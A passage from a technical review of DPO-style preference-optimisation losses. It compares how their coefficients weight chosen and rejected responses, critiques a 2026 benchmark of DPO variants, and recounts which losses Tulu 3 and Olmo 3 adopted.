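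The explanation fits the results, but the tasks were labelled "easy" and "hard" after the scores were known. Another difficulty is that the tuned values of β are so small that the weights barely change until the policy has moved a long way. If a chosen response has lost 30 in log-probability and the rejected one 50, both coefficients under DPO, IPO, APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are still between 96% and 102% of their initial values, so all five losses push in almost the same direction.

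They differ only after much larger changes. If the losses are 300 and 500, DPO and IPO still weight the two responses equally, while the pointwise losses push the chosen response up 1.2 to 1.7 times as hard as they push the rejected one down. The pairwise methods' lead must therefore come from pairs with changes this large, from the different learning rates, or from both. Measuring the log-ratios during training could show which.

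The study also doesn't test most of the reweighting schemes. It includes IPO's linear weight, SimPO's target margin and three of the losses with separate coefficients, but omits multipliers based on quality gaps or the current policy, corrections for label noise, focal weights and token weights. It uses only fixed datasets, and language models judged the chat responses and summaries.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, using five random seeds for each, and found none significantly better than DPO. It estimates that the choice of loss changes results by about one percentage point, the type of training by about ten, and the size of the model by about fifty.

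The significance test corrected for the number of comparisons, so with five runs per method, a variant had to lead DPO by about 2.7 times the standard deviation between runs to pass. The result rules out large gains at this scale but not small ones, and one small model is not enough evidence for the study's conclusion that practitioners can "safely use vanilla DPO".

### Losses in released models

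Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the original DPO loss appeared in May 2023, but that developers took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made it work well. Models such as Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 then made it popular.

For the next Tülu release, the developers compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so they adopted it. Like Uni-DPO, it divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. It has no target margin, in line with Meng and colleagues' ablation. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss with β = 5 to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with β = 0.025.

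*Olmo 3* (2025), which also uses DPO, attributes its progress in preference training to better pairs. Using newer models to write the responses brought no improvement over the OLMo 2 data. The developers got better results from GPT-judged pairs that they built with the quality gap between responses in mind. Adding pairs that matched a strong model's response with a weak one's helped further, because the two kinds of data improved different skills. They also controlled for length during DPO, which made the model's answers much shorter but somewhat reduced its performance.
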